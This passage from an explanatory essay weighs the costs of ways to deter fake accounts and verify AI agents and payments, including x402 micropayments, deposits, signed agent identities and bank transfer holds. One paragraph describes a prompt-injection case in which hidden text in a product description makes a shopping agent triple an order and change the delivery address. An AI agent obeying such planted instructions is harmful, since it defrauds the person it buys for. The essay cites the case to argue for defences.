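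That wouldn't be enough by itself, because a tout could pay real people up to £100 each to buy a ticket and hand it over. The venue would also have to check at the door that each ticket holder is the buyer.

A site can count people without requiring them to act in person. In Porcelli's scheme, a person can let a program use their quota, so an agent could book a fan's seat and the site would still count one buyer. The count works only within one site, though. A woman who visits three sites appears once on each, and nobody can tell that the three visitors are the same person. If three offices paid out the same relief grant, they would need a single site for claims to stop people from collecting it more than once.

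Large platforms don't have a reliable count of the people who use them. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false.

### Cheaper things to check

A service that doesn't need to count people has several alternatives. The costs in this table are illustrative, and most come from the examples below.

| Alternative | Cost to an honest user | What it protects | Who gets past it |
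|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per request | About 1 cent | Servers and lost advertising | Anyone who earns more than the fee |
| Limit on new accounts | A wait, for those who reach the limit | Cash and stock | People with many accounts |
| Refundable deposit | £1.20 a year on £20 | Services that can spot abuse later | Fakes that nobody spots |
| Signed agent identity | Almost nothing | Sites and well-known agents, against impostors | Agents that don't sign |
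| Proof of authorisation | Seconds to set up | Buyers and sellers | Hijacked agents that stay within their limits |
| Delay before a large payment | A day's wait | Savings and company funds | Criminals whose victims stay convinced |
| Call-back on a known number | Ten minutes | Savings and company funds | Criminals who pose as new contacts |

### Charging programs for access

Until recently, a site couldn't charge a few cents for a page, because collecting the payment cost more than the price. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) lists the standard US card fee at Stripe, a payment company, as 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a 31-cent sale, that would leave the seller a tenth of a cent.

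A protocol called x402 lets agents pay without cards. When an agent requests a page, the server replies with "402 Payment Required", a long-neglected web status code, and gives a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that holds the value of a dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. A go-between called a facilitator verifies the payment and records it on a blockchain, and the server releases the page.

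*Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) describes a Cloudflare service that lets sites charge for requests, with example prices from a tenth of a cent to $2. The buyer needs no account because the payment acts as the credential. At 1 cent per request, a million junk requests would cost the sender $10,000. A site can charge only visitors who haven't logged in, so regular readers who log in would pay nothing. Charging everyone would burden honest people too, which was also a problem with proposals to charge email senders.

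Shahidi and colleagues expect social networks to consider charging for each post. Fake comments have sold for about 5 cents each, so a 10-cent charge would make that trade unprofitable. But someone who posts ten times a day would pay $365 a year.

It isn't clear how many agents are paying yet. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the analysis firm Chainalysis's count of 138 million agent payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced nearly as many, 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of these payments, the money went back to the same wallet or circled within a closed group. In another 64%, it moved between wallets that appeared to be linked. The paper concludes that independent purchases were worth between $188,000, the amount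 it could trace to a named service, and $20.3 million.

Hodge (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. Hodge started with $52.7 million in transactions on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025) appeared to come from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. The test may miss agents that repeatedly pay the same service the same price.

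The x402 totals also show how easily people can inflate a count when nobody has to prove they are separate buyers. Ling and colleagues calculate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in network fees, or about a quarter of a cent each. The facilitators pay those fees.

### Limits and deposits

Limiting what a new account can do caps the damage from a fake, even if the service never detects it. Ana's payment service gets 1,000 fake applicants a year, and each costs it £500. Instead of checking everyone, it could limit withdrawals from each new account to £50 in the first month and look for fraud during that time.

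If it finds 80% of the fakes in time, those cost £50 each and the rest cost £500, for a total of £140,000. Suppose one in ten of the 99,000 real applicants wants to withdraw more than £50, and the wait costs each of them £5. That adds £49,500:

| Policy | Fraud losses | Cost of prevention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £500,000 | £0 | £500,000 |
| Identity check | £100,000 | £268,300 | £368,300 |
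| First-month limit | £140,000 | £49,500 | £189,500 |

The limit lets more fraud through but costs society about half as much overall. It remains cheaper as long as the service finds at least 40% of the fakes within the month. The limit therefore suits services that see a lot of an account's behaviour, such as banks, better than those that see little.

Fraudsters could respond by opening more accounts. A British phone number costs them about 10p, so a £50 allowance still leaves plenty of profit. Under the same assumptions, the identity check becomes the cheaper policy once the service gets more than about 5,600 fakes a year. The service would then do better to combine a smaller allowance with a modest check.

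A site has to recognise returning visitors to enforce any limit. According to Cloudflare, access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but not all three. On the open web, a blocked visitor can come back as someone new. Cloudflare expects sites that can't solve this to demand accounts for everything, which would end offers such as three free articles a month. PACT, the proposal for anonymous endorsements, is meant to let sites limit visitors without identifying them.

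Deposits work for services that can eventually spot abuse. Suppose a service takes £20 from each new user and returns it after a year of good behaviour. At 5% interest, that costs an honest user £1, plus an average of 20p if the service wrongly keeps one deposit in a hundred. If the service finds 80% of fakes, each fake costs its owner an average of £16, or 13 times what an honest user pays. The best ratio Laurie and Clayton found for email puzzles was eight.

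But someone who has to borrow the £20 deposit at 40% interest would pay £8, and some people couldn't raise £20 at all. Deposits also don't work for opinion polls, because nobody can tell which answers were fake.

### Agents that show who they are

A site that wants to admit some agents can tell them apart by their Web Bot Auth signatures. An agent signs its requests with its operator's private key, and the site checks the signature against a public key that the operator publishes online. This costs both sides very little and makes it much harder for a scraper to pose as a well-known company's agent.

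In the current draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) state that the signature shows only that someone who holds a key from a particular address signed the message. It doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, designed the system for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

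*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. Six imitated ordinary browser traffic, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. By April 2026, Cloudflare also named Google and Amazon's cloud business among the companies that sign requests from their platforms. Still, *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that a voluntary system doesn't work against agents that don't identify themselves.

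Agents may also have reasons to stay anonymous. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices. An agent that announces whom it works for loses that advantage.

A signed identity doesn't show that an AI model is involved, because an ordinary script can use one too. Services built for agents want to keep scripts from flooding them with junk. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes a test in which the visitor answers a question about a long passage. Eight language models answered correctly 96.5% of the time. They used an average of 1,647 tokens, the chunks of text by which AI companies charge. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost about a sixth of a cent.

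### Proof that a person gave permission

A seller usually needs to know whether the customer approved a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a framework for checking this. For example, Ana could sign a statement that her agent may buy one fridge for up to £400 before Friday, and a shop could refuse anything outside those terms. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a similar check for subscriptions, using a token that links an agent to a person's existing account without revealing who the person is.

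Papper writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that Cloudflare's new identity tool gives an agent a readable name tied to a Cloudflare account, and that agents choose whether to use it. Roberts (2026) reports that the tool will let merchants confirm that an agent is acting on a customer's behalf, but the name wouldn't show that Ana wanted the fridge. It would help a shop stop one person from using dozens of agents to claim dozens of free trials, at least if the shop gave trials only to named agents.

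The right agent, acting with its owner's genuine permission, can also be tricked. In Winn's example, an attacker hides instructions in a product description, and an agent that reads them triples the order and changes the delivery address. If Ana's signed terms included her address and a quantity of one, the shop would reject the altered order, but few people will think of every term that matters.

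Spending limits reduce the damage from terms that people forget. Cloudflare wallet owners will be able to set an agent's total allowance, largest single payment and approved sellers, and a person can approve exceptions. Papper observes that people worry much less about an agent with $10 than one with $1,000.

These limits have to be in place before a payment is made. An x402 payment can settle in under a second and nobody can reverse it, and Hodge notes that no human approves it, so a bank has no chance to hold or review it. Most of these payments are also too small to trigger a bank's usual alarms.

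### Three ways to protect a £50,000 transfer

Bank transfers are slower and larger, so a bank has more choice. Imagine a bank whose business customers make 10,000 transfers a year of £50,000 each to people they haven't paid before. Twenty of these are frauds, which cost £1 million in total:

- In four, a thief has got into the customer's account.
- In eight, the customer pays a criminal who is posing as a supplier or a boss.
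- In eight, the customer pays into a fake investment.

The bank could require a face scan before each transfer. The scan costs £1, stops 90% of thieves and wrongly refuses 2% of customers, and each wrong refusal costs £40. It doesn't stop a customer who has been fooled into making the transfer, because the face is the customer's own.

Instead, the bank could hold each transfer for a day and alert the customer. Thieves can't collect until the hold ends, and some deceived customers have second thoughts or mention the payment to a colleague. Suppose the hold stops three-quarters of the thieves and a quarter of the other frauds, and the wait costs customers an average of £10 per transfer.

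The bank could also ring the customer on the number it already has, and ask the customer to ring the payee on a number they had before the request arrived. The calls take £6 worth of time and stop 90% of the thieves and impostors. The calls don't help with fake investments, because the customer has no earlier number to ring.

| Option | Frauds stopped, out of 20 | Cost per year | Net saving per year |
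|---|---|---|---|
| Face scan | 3.6 | £18,000 | £162,000 |
| One-day hold | 7 | £100,000 | £250,000 |
| Call-back | 10.8 | £60,000 | £480,000 |

The identity check is the cheapest option and saves the least. If the bank has already introduced the call-back, adding the face scan would save another £18,000 a year, which is exactly what it costs. Adding the hold would gain the bank about £25,000, because it stops some of the fake investments that the calls miss.

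The answer depends on the size of the payment. If one transfer in 500 is still a fraud, none of the three is worthwhile below £5,000, and the hold saves more than the face scan only above about £24,000, because waiting costs too much on smaller payments. If the bank's software can pick out the riskiest 10% of transfers, and these contain 70% of the fraud, holding only those transfers costs £10,000 a year. The hold then saves more than the face scan at every size of payment and is worthwhile above about £2,000.

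The face scan does better when thieves commit more of the fraud. For £50,000 transfers, it does better than the hold on every payment once thieves commit about 42% of the frauds. In the European figures for 2024, criminals who tricked customers into paying took 74% of the money lost to bank transfer fraud, so thieves took at most 26%.

Better AI would probably widen the gap. If forged video cut the face scan's success against thieves from 90% to 40%, the scan's net saving would fall from £162,000 to £62,000. The hold would still work as well against thieves, because it doesn't depend on telling a real face from a fake one. A criminal with a cloned voice can ring the customer posing as a supplier, but can't answer the supplier's own phone without taking over the line.
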